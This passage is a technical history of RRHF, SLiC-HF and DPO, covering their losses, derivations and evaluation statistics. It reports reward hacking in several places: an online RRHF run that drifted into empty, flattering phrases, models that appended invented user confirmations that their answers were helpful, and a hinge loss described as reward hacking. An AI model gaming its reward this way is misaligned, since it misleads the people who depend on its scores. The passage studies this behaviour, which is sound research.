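A reward model's scores are weak evidence for methods that train on those same scores, so Yuan and colleagues also hired two people to compare responses. In the final version of the paper, RRHF has 28 wins, 52 ties and 20 losses against PPO, with both methods starting from Alpaca. Those figures add up to 100, but according to an appendix, each comparison used 25 pairs. All nine figures in the human evaluation table are multiples of four, so they are almost certainly percentages. The actual counts would then be 7 wins, 13 ties and 5 losses.

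RRHF won 7 of the 12 human comparisons that had a winner. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least that uneven about 77% of the time, and the result is compatible with RRHF winning anywhere from about 32% to 81% of such comparisons. Yuan and colleagues write in the main text that RRHF outperformed PPO and in the abstract that the two were comparable, but the human data can't establish either claim.

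A full 100 comparisons would have helped only somewhat. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that if 65% of people prefer one system, a sample of 100 shows a significant difference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 does so only about 30% of the time. Their example has no ties, but with half the judgments tied, only about 50 of 100 comparisons would favor one side or the other, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 20 would arise by chance about 31% of the time. Small samples were common in the field. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, gives a median of 100 texts per human evaluation.

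The two judges also disagreed fairly often. On 19 pairs that both labeled, they gave the same answer for 12 and opposite answers for one. On the other six, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

The comparison with the dataset is much clearer. RRHF's responses won 15 of 25 pairs against the human-preferred replies, lost 2 and tied 8 (60%, 8% and 32%). A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 400. It shows that RRHF produced better replies than the dataset's, but the judges did not compare RRHF with the original Alpaca, which already scored higher than those replies on the reward model.

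### A best-of-n learner

Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ responses to each prompt and returns only the one to which a reward model gives the highest reward. It requires no training of the language model, but every answer takes $n$ generations. Yuan and colleagues found that an RRHF model came close to the reward of the best training response with a single generated response, and they called RRHF a "best-of-n learner".

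The table gives their results for Alpaca. The second and third columns describe the responses in the training set, and the last two describe the trained model on test prompts.

| Responses used for training | Average reward | Average reward of the best per prompt | Reward after training | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 | 18.88 |
| Four from Alpaca | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 | 13.66 |
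| Two from the dataset, four from Alpaca (beam search) | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 | 14.37 |
| Two from the dataset, four from Alpaca (diverse beam search) | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| The same, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 | 14.31 |
| The same, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 | 14.51 |

In the first four rows, the trained model's reward is within 0.07 of the average for the best response. The paper expresses the finding as an equation:

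$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\, R(x,y) = \max_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y_i \sim \rho_i}\, R(x,y_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the source of response $i$. This seems to have the maximum in the wrong place. As printed, it equates the trained model with whichever single source is best on average. The experiments support a stronger statement, in which the maximum is inside the expectation and the model matches the best response to each prompt. If one source scores 1 on cooking questions and −1 on tax questions, and another scores the reverse, each averages 0 but the best response always scores 1. Alpaca's own replies averaged −1.18 and the preferred dataset replies −1.24, yet the trained model reached −1.02, better than either source.

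The quality of the responses therefore matters more than the starting model. When Yuan and colleagues trained on the two dataset replies alone, LLaMA, Alpaca and Alpaca-sft all ended with a reward-model score of −1.31. That was a large improvement for LLaMA but a decline for Alpaca, the best starting model, which had scored −1.18 before this training. The result also limits how far "reward-model-free" describes RRHF. People had already ranked the two dataset replies, but the gains over Alpaca's starting score came from newly sampled responses, which a reward model had to rank.

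Training in rounds can improve the responses. The trained model writes a new set, the reward model scores it, and training begins again. Liu and colleagues had already gained another 0.23 points of ROUGE-1 from a second round of BRIO, and had suggested generating candidates continuously from the current model as future work. Two further rounds of RRHF raised the reward from −1.02 to −0.94. Human judges preferred the second-round model in only 8% of comparisons, apparently 2 pairs out of 25, and called the rest ties.

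Meanwhile the rewards of the best training responses rose much faster, from −0.95 to −0.65. Some of that improvement seems to have been fake, because models trained on their own newer samples often continued past the end of their reply and generated a further exchange in which the user confirms that the answer was harmless and helpful. The reward model gave these additions high scores. Yuan and colleagues cut them from the test responses but not from the training responses. When they left them in both, test rewards again came close to those of the best training responses.

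### Leaving out the KL penalty

RRHF samples from the starting model before training begins. The policy and the reference model are still identical at that point, so the log-ratio in PPO's KL penalty would be zero for each sample. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the KL term "degenerates" and left it out.

This explains why subtracting a penalty from the rewards at the sampling stage would change nothing, but not why the model would stay close to its starting point later. The ratio can move away from zero after the first update, and RRHF's loss doesn't measure it.

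The fixed set of responses is a better explanation for why the Alpaca runs remained stable. A model that learns to imitate the best of six existing responses is unlikely to write something far outside that set. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the model that supplies the samples. For six responses, the bound is 0.96. It is only a rough guide to RRHF, because RRHF's responses came from a dataset and from beam search instead of independent sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that best-of-n gains more reward than reinforcement learning for the same KL divergence.

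Yuan and colleagues tested an online version of RRHF, in which the model in training wrote the responses instead of drawing on a fixed set. A new copy of the model took over the sampling every 32 steps. The average reward quickly rose to 0.34, far above any other run, while perplexity reached 63.78. The model had learned to answer with friendly, empty phrases, thanking the user and offering more help. Each new copy's responses scored slightly higher than the last copy's, and the ranking loss favored the best of them, so training could keep moving toward text that the reward model rated far too highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls this problem overoptimization, which means optimizing a reward model until the true objective gets worse.

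Yuan and colleagues then subtracted a KL penalty from the rewards, with a coefficient of 0.01. The reward fell to −0.86 and perplexity to 19.76. This was the best reward of any run on this dataset that didn't collapse, ahead of PPO and three rounds of offline RRHF. But the run needed a reference model, a reward model during training and a KL coefficient, which they acknowledged went against their aim. They suggested offline RRHF for teams with limited resources and accepted that online methods might reach higher rewards.

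Working offline from a fixed set of responses keeps the text fluent only if those responses are good enough to imitate. When RRHF trained LLaMA this way, perplexity rose from 20.78 to 67.12, higher than in the failed online run. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to LLaMA's lack of instruction training. The sampling method also mattered. With ordinary beam search, the same model ended with a perplexity of 17.03 and a slightly better reward, −1.27 instead of −1.34.

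Perplexity can also fail to reveal that a model's output has become repetitive. In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Online RRHF without a KL penalty scored 0.990, compared with 0.796 for PPO without a penalty and 0.861 for offline RRHF. But the online RRHF model recommended the film in nearly the same sentence whatever the review was about, even after a passage complaining about one of the characters. Its perplexity was 32.081, and all four RRHF runs fell between 32.077 and 32.088. Yuan and colleagues found the repetition only because the nearly identical perplexities led them to read the samples. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reward to 0.635, close to PPO's 0.626 with the same coefficient.

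### Wombat

The Anthropic experiments mixed the model's own responses with those in the dataset. Yuan and colleagues used more sources for Wombat, a chatbot they trained to show how RRHF could produce a model like ChatGPT. They took the 52,000 prompts that the Stanford team had used for Alpaca and collected five responses to each: two from ChatGPT, one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one from LLaMA and one from Alpaca.

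ChatGPT also scored each response from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum served as the reward. About 46,000 prompts produced usable ratings. Training from Alpaca took four hours on eight processors. Alibaba DAMO Academy (2023) released the model, Wombat, for research use only on 13 April, two days after the preprint. The model card describes it as aligned with ChatGPT, which stood in for human preferences.

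The team compared Wombat with other models on 80 questions from the test set for Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA. Wombat scored a total of 616 to Alpaca's 567, and 612 to 574 against a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses. It lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669, which Yuan and colleagues attributed mainly to Wombat's weaker logical reasoning. They do not say who or what assigned the scores.

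They took the result as evidence that RRHF easily outperforms SFT. The second comparison is the relevant one because both models had learned from ChatGPT's answers, but they differed in more than the loss. Wombat started from Alpaca, had two ChatGPT responses per prompt to choose from, and learned from ChatGPT's ratings as well as its text. Some of Wombat's lead could have come from imitating the better of the two responses, and there is no Wombat run without the ranking loss to test this.

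The paper's sample answers also show that ChatGPT's ratings for correctness guaranteed little. The model said that wombats live in New Zealand as well as Australia. When asked to help a six-year-old add 6 and 7 without revealing the answer, it gave the answer, 13, in its first line.

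## Mid-May 2023: SLiC-HF applies Google's calibration loss to human feedback

Yuan and colleagues had taken RRHF's ranking loss from another group's work. SLiC-HF followed five weeks later, but five of its six authors had also written the SLiC paper, which it extends. Zhao and colleagues kept SLiC's simplest loss but used human preferences, instead of similarity to a reference summary, to decide which of two texts is better. These preferences either come directly from labelers or are predicted by a model trained on their choices.

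### The loss

For a prompt $x$ with a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The first term is SLiC's rank loss, a hinge loss on plain sums of log-probabilities with a margin $\delta$. Zhao and colleagues set the margin to 1, so this term falls to zero once the better response is about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one. SLiC's final setting had been 10. The second term is cross-entropy on a target text, with weight $\lambda$.

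Some later papers use the name SLiC for a different loss. For example, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hinge to ratios between the trained model's probabilities and a reference model's, whereas the 2023 loss contains no reference model.

### Cross-entropy in place of the KL penalty

SLiC-HF avoids keeping PPO's reference model in memory by using cross-entropy, which is closely related to the KL divergence in the opposite direction:

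$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so it has no gradient. The second is the cross-entropy on texts sampled from the reference model. A developer who has such texts can therefore reduce this divergence without loading the reference model.

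Zhao and colleagues tried both the human-written summaries from SFT and the best of the SFT model's own samples as target text. The human summaries only approximate what the SFT model would write, but SFT had trained it to imitate them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) rely on a similar approximation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* when they interpret falling probabilities of preferred responses as growing divergence from the reference model.

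RLHF's penalty and cross-entropy penalize divergence in opposite directions. RLHF's penalty is an average over what the trained model writes, so it rises steeply when that model writes something the reference model almost never would. Cross-entropy is an average over the target texts and mainly penalizes the model for making them less probable. Suppose the SFT model produces a certain stock summary once in a million attempts, and training raises that to 20% while scaling down everything else in proportion. The divergence RLHF penalizes is then 2.26, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.22. If the original frequency had been one in a thousand, the figures would be 0.88 and 0.22. Cross-entropy is therefore a weaker defense against a model repeatedly producing one odd kind of text that scores highly.

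As in BRIO, it does help keep probability from shifting to texts outside the compared pairs. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, later gave a theoretical proof that adding an SFT loss to DPO's loss limits overoptimization.

In SLiC-HF's own setting, however, the cross-entropy term seems to have made little difference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) varied its weight from 0 to 500 in a follow-up from the same team, *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. The win rate, judged by Google's language model PaLM 2-L, stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. Something else must have kept the model usable, perhaps the low learning rate and the team's practice of keeping the checkpoint that scored best during training.

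### Two sources of pairs

The training data came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study that used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Many Reddit users end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The SFT data paired about 117,000 posts with these summaries. The preference data were about 64,000 human comparisons between two summaries of the same post.

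SLiC-HF-direct trains on those comparisons as they are, with the summary the labeler chose as $y_w$ and the other as $y_l$. It needs no reward model or newly sampled text, and the engineering is almost the same as for SFT. The drawback is that the model being trained wrote none of these summaries. They came from the Reddit users and from various OpenAI models, including some already trained with PPO.

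SLiC-HF-sample-rank instead follows SLiC and has the SFT model write eight summaries of each post. A separate model, trained on the human comparisons, then decides which are better. Zhao and colleagues tried two designs for this judge:

- The reward model reads a post with one summary and answers "Good" or "Bad". The probability of "Good" serves as the score.
- The ranking model reads a post with two summaries and answers "A" or "B".

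The ranking model agreed with 73.23% of held-out human choices and the reward model with 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues had expected this, because the ranking model compares two summaries at a time, as the labelers did. A reward model has to turn those comparisons into separate scores, which adds noise.

The ranking model ranks the eight summaries in a knockout tournament. Four matches leave four winners, two more leave two, and a final picks the best. Each match supplies one training pair, so the tournament yields seven pairs from seven calls to the ranking model. Comparing every possible pair would take 28 calls. A tournament always produces a winner, even if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

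The tournament's winner is the better text in three of the seven pairs, while each first-round loser appears only once. Liu, Zhao and colleagues noted that this skews the data toward summaries with high rewards. In a test with a different loss, playing the whole tournament instead of only the first round raised the win rate from 88.63% to 90.69% as judged by the ranking model. The win rate as judged by PaLM 2-L hardly changed, going from 68.51% to 68.57%.

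Only the direct variant is reward-model-free, since the ranking model in sample-rank does the work of a reward model.

### Results on Reddit posts

T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter Google model, generated the summaries. The ranking and reward models were versions of T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, because smaller ones did not train reliably. To measure progress, Zhao and colleagues had the ranking model compare each new summary with the one the Reddit user had written. The table shows how often it chose the new summary. All three SLiC-HF rows use the human summaries as cross-entropy targets.

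| Training | Average words | Win rate against the user's summary |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further SFT on summaries that labelers preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples, chosen by the reward model | 27.7 | 63.24% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples, chosen by the ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
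| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

Further SFT and sample-rank both used eight samples per post and the same ranking model. Further SFT, which imitates the best sample, scored 65.43%, while sample-rank, which compares better samples with worse ones, scored 86.21%. Yuan and colleagues had also found with RRHF that the ranking loss helped more than copying the best response.

Using the best samples as cross-entropy targets gave 85.51%, so the method doesn't need human-written summaries at this stage. Raising the number of samples from 8 to 64 increased the result only to 86.41%. Using a larger generator helped more, with SLiC-HF raising an 11-billion-parameter SFT model from 62.34% to 96.10%.

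These win rates overstate SLiC-HF's performance, because the ranking model used to measure them also picked the training pairs for the best result. That may account for part of that result's lead over the version that used the reward model. The 2023 follow-up gives a better check because it also used PaLM 2-L as a judge, and PaLM 2-L had no role in training. In a nearly identical setup without the cross-entropy term, the direct variant had a win rate of 86.92% under the ranking model but 60.54% under PaLM 2-L. For sample-rank, the figures were 90.15% and 67.34%. Both variants still beat the users' summaries under PaLM 2-L, but by less, and the direct variant's win rate dropped more. Liu, Zhao and colleagues described the hinge loss as showing reward hacking on this dataset.

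### Why the direct variant's summaries kept growing

During direct training the loss fell as expected, but the summaries never stopped getting longer. Sample-rank converged without this problem. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the direct variant had this problem because it trained on summaries unlike the model's own.

Summing log-probabilities over tokens probably contributed to the growth in length. Suppose a 24-token summary and a 40-token one both average −0.8 per token, which gives log-likelihoods of −19.2 and −32.0. If the labeler preferred the long one, the hinge term is 13.8, and training makes the long summary more probable and the short one less so. If the labeler preferred the short one, its log-likelihood is already higher by 12.8, so the hinge term is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Comparisons in which the labeler preferred the longer summary therefore have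 more influence on training. This can't be the whole explanation, because sample-rank uses the same loss and its summaries also grew by more than half.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with the problem by using the ranking model to choose when to stop training. They ran it on saved checkpoints and kept the one with the highest win rate, the 82.92% in the table. That checkpoint's summaries averaged 41 words. Although the direct variant's loss needs no reward model, its reported result depended on one. A team without a ranking model would need another way to choose a stopping point, such as human evaluation.

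Early stopping also mattered in 2024, when Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit data. They used several losses, including the later hinge loss that contains a reference model. When they let the models move far from the reference, most did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

### Human judgments

For each of 100 posts, three raters hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared four summaries. The SLiC-HF model was the sample-rank version with the best samples as targets.

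| | User's own | SFT | Further SFT | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Judged factual | 94.16% | 94.85% | 94.85% | 96.56% |

The remaining 4% were ties. This lead is large enough to be convincing even with 100 posts, and it doesn't depend on the ranking model. The factual accuracy result is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with a total of 291 individual judgments, which would put SLiC-HF five judgments ahead of the SFT model. Zhao and colleagues also compared summaries with similar lengths relative to the user's own summary, and SLiC-HF still beat the SFT models.

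The comparison with RLHF used summaries that OpenAI had released from its 2020 study. Raters saw one summary from each system.

| Google's model | OpenAI's model | Preference for Google's | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% to 44% | 23.7 and 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF, ranking model | PPO | 66% to 34% | 36.9 and 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | PPO | 56% to 44% | 38.4 and 33.0 |

Only the 66% to 34% result was statistically significant. If each test used 100 posts, as the four-way test did, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 about 27% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 66 to 34 about 0.2% of the time.

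The first row shows that Google's SFT model had a small lead over OpenAI's SFT model before either learned from preferences. The lead in the third row is the same size, so there is no sign that the version of SLiC-HF with a reward model gained more from preference training than OpenAI's model gained from PPO. The extra gain came from the ranking model, which is a separate choice from the loss.

Length accounts for some of the remaining advantage. SLiC-HF's summaries were about four words longer than OpenAI's in the second test, and Zhao and colleagues write that the two systems did about equally well once they controlled for length. Length had helped OpenAI's summaries too. Stiennon and colleagues found that it explained about a third of their PPO model's gain over supervised training, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that, on three datasets, RLHF relied on longer responses to a surprising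 extent.

The systems also differed in other ways. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model used a single decoder to read the post and write the summary, while Google's T5 used an encoder to read and a decoder to write. Google's generator was much smaller than OpenAI's, but its 11-billion-parameter judge was larger than OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. Google generated its summaries with beam search, while OpenAI's final evaluations took the most probable token at each step. OpenAI had also trained its model to suit its own labelers, whom researchers had coached on what makes a good summary. Google's raters were different people with different instructions.

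A PPO run on T5 with the same ranking data would have removed most of these differences, but it would have been a lot of work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a later reproduction of the OpenAI study, lists more than 20 implementation details, such as starting the value model from the reward model's weights. The human evaluations show that Google's whole system could match or beat OpenAI's older one, but without such a run they can't show that the SLiC-HF loss is better than PPO.

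### Memory and sampling compared with PPO

The case that SLiC-HF needs fewer computing resources is stronger, because most of the difference follows from how the methods work. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' comparison, where $p$ is the number of parameters in the model being trained and all four networks in PPO are the same size.

| | PPO | Sample-rank | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models needed | Reward, value and SFT models | Ranking or reward model | None |
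| Parameters in memory during training | $4p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Parameters updated per step | $2p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Summaries sampled | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
| Summaries that can be sampled in parallel | One batch | The whole training set | Not applicable |

The memory row covers only the weights. With gradients and optimizer statistics included, SLiC-HF needs as much memory as SFT, which is about 45% of what PPO needs, compared with 25% for the weights alone.

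Sample-rank doesn't use many fewer samples than PPO. The figure of 800,000 may be low, since the text of the paper describes eight samples for each of 123,169 posts, or about 985,000. Sample-rank saves time because the SFT model stays fixed while it writes the summaries, so a team with enough processors could generate them all at once. PPO changes the model after every batch, so each batch has to wait for the one before it. Zhao and colleagues give OpenAI's batch size as 512, but that was the setting for a smaller model. The 6.7-billion-parameter model used 256, so a million samples take about 3,900 rounds. In sample-rank, the encoder also needs to read each post only once for all eight summaries, which helps when posts are much longer than their summaries.

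Scoring can happen in parallel for the same reason. SLiC-HF also has no value model. Zhao and colleagues conjectured that judging an unfinished summary is hard even for people and that doing without such judgments makes training more stable.

Stiennon and colleagues had reported using about 320 GPU-days to train their larger model with PPO. Zhao and colleagues compared parameters and samples, not training time, so the size of the speedup is unknown. Their table also leaves out the compute used to train the judge. Sample-rank required fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter judge to supply pairs for a 770-million-parameter model, then running the judge about seven times for every post.

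## Late May 2023: DPO derives a loss from the RLHF objective

RRHF and SLiC-HF each started from an existing ranking loss. Rafailov and colleagues, who posted DPO on 29 May, started from the RLHF objective. They took a known formula for the policy that maximizes this objective and turned it into a loss on pairs of responses. Under certain assumptions, minimizing that loss gives the same model as fitting a reward model and then perfectly optimizing a policy against it. The derivation needs only logarithms and one fact about the KL divergence.

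### The best policy for a given reward

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy whose own responses have the highest average value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Take a prompt that asks how often to water a basil plant, and imagine that only three responses are possible. A is "Every day", B is "When the soil feels dry", and C is "When the soil feels dry, usually every two or three days". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that always answers C earns a reward of 2 but pays a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, for a total of −0.30. Keeping the reference model's probabilities costs nothing and earns an average of 0.5. The best policy is a compromise:

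$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to one. For the basil question, the multiplication gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15, so the new probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A smaller $\beta$ penalizes drift less, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the probabilities would be 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

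To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this in place of $r$ in the RLHF objective makes the reference model cancel:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

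Averaged over the policy's own responses, the last term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The total therefore can't exceed $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.77 for the basil question, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. (The published appendix has $+Z(x)$ in one line where it should have $-\log Z(x)$. The slip is harmless, because $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy.)

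This formula predates DPO. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work for it, including a 2007 paper on robot control. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the solution to a minimum relative entropy problem and cites a 2008 paper. The formula was hard to use because computing $Z$ means adding up a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ responses of 20 tokens alone.

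### The step that removes Z

The second equation above expresses the reward through the policy. In the basil example, the logs of the ratios between new and old probabilities are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and adding log $Z$ = 0.77 recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The equation still contains $Z$, but $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z$ drops out:

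$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The difference between C and B is 1.23 − 0.23 = 1, which means a 73% chance that a person prefers C. This calculation doesn't require $Z$.

Using this cancellation to train a language model was DPO's new step. Developers already trained reward models by adjusting a reward function until it predicted labelers' choices. Once the reward is written in terms of the policy, the same procedure adjusts the policy. The loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of each score:

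$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the link between reward and policy comes entirely from the KL-penalized objective. Developers use Bradley-Terry only to model the choices, so they can replace it with a different preference model, such as one that allows ties.

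Each training pair requires four log-likelihoods, two from the model in training and two from the reference model. The two models start out identical, so every log-ratio is initially zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-likelihoods once and store them. If both models stay in memory instead, together they need 20 bytes per parameter by the count used earlier for PPO, half of PPO's 40.

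The loss has no separate penalty term, but the coefficient $\beta$ still controls drift. A larger $\beta$ lets the model fit the same preferences while moving less. For example, predicting that people prefer one response 73% of the time requires an input of 1 to the logistic function. To produce that input, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 2 when $\beta = 0.5$.

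### "Secretly a reward model"

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Their proof groups reward functions into equivalence classes. Two reward functions belong to the same class if, for each prompt, they differ only by a constant. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the basil responses are in the same class as 10, 11 and 12. All members of a class predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. The optimal policy is the same because adding a constant to the reward multiplies every term in the formula for $\pi^*$ by the same factor, which then cancels.

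They proved in Theorem 1 that every class contains a reward function of the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some language model $\pi$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. They also proved that each class contains only one such function. For the basil question, it gives rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, the version for which $Z$ equals 1.

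The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this correspondence. Given a reference model and a value of $\beta$, any language model that gives every response some probability is the exact RLHF optimum for one class of rewards. The implicit reward in the loss, $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y)$, belongs to this class and equals $\beta$ times the difference between the response's log-likelihood under the language model and under the reference model. DPO therefore still fits a reward function, but it uses the network that writes the responses instead of a separate reward model.

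The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how probable the response is. In the basil example, C has the highest implicit reward, but the best policy still writes B more often because C started out so improbable. Wills, Li and colleagues stress in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that getting these changes in probability right doesn't guarantee better generated text. A model can predict every comparison correctly while making both responses in a pair less probable.

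Rafailov and colleagues also used the correspondence to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting $\beta \log Z$ from every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, but without some such baseline, gradient estimates from samples can be very noisy. PPO's value model provides a baseline, but it can be hard to train. The InstructGPT team used human demonstrations to set the zero point of the reward, which amounts to estimating the baseline from a single sample. DPO's implicit rewards already include the baseline. The explanation is plausible, but Rafailov and colleagues based it on the form of the equations and reported no experiment that isolates this cause.

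### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) includes a proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if the data contain people's true preference probabilities and those probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real training data and language models satisfy these conditions only approximately.

Bradley-Terry requires more than a consistent ranking. In the basil example, people choose C over B 73% of the time and B over A 73% of the time, so the model requires them to choose C over A 88% of the time. If they did so only 75% of the time, they would still rank the three responses consistently, but no set of rewards would fit their choices. Wills and colleagues measured this mismatch by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses, a sum that is zero for every triangle exactly when Bradley-Terry holds.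 They proved that a more flexible model can't remove the resulting error. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss misrepresent human preferences in the same way, so the error doesn't by itself favor RLHF over DPO.

Gaps in the data affect DPO and RLHF differently. If the comparisons include only responses A and B, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities the model gives them. A model that writes a third response, C, 98% of the time can have the same loss as one that writes it 10% of the time, even if C is nonsense. RLHF samples from the model during training, so it would keep drawing C and applying the KL penalty to it.

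Song, Swamy and colleagues proved a theorem about this difference. DPO can guarantee a good policy only under global coverage, which means that no possible policy makes any response more than a fixed number of times as probable as the reference model does. RLHF with fresh samples needs this bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. Taken literally, global coverage is unrealistic for language models. If there are $10^{94}$ possible responses, the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-94}$ or less, and a policy that always wrote that response would make it at least $10^{94}$ times as probable. The theorem covers only the worst case, though, and a particular training run may do much better.

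The formula for $\pi^*$ also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. When it can't, DPO can lower the average reward, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$, which gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more probable and the second, which is the best, less probable. If almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO fits them by raising $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$, $\theta$ ends up close to 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to about 9%, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. RLHF would first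 learn all three rewards and then choose $\theta$ to suit them, so in this setting it never does worse than the starting policy.

A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. Language models have billions, but Gopalan and colleagues argue that this is still few compared with the number of possible prompts and responses, so the problem can't disappear entirely. Song, Swamy and colleagues found that sharing parameters between responses can also help, because it lets DPO raise the probability of good responses that aren't in the training data. A policy with a separate parameter for every response may instead raise the probability of bad ones.

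Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to make each preferred response more probable than the dispreferred one. The basil example violates this condition, since people prefer C to B but the best policy writes B more often. Yet every step of the derivation still works, and DPO's target is the same policy as RLHF's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also favors the dispreferred response in such cases. They have found a real weakness in both methods, which is that a poor reference model can outweigh the preference data.

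### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss shows how DPO treats individual pairs during training:

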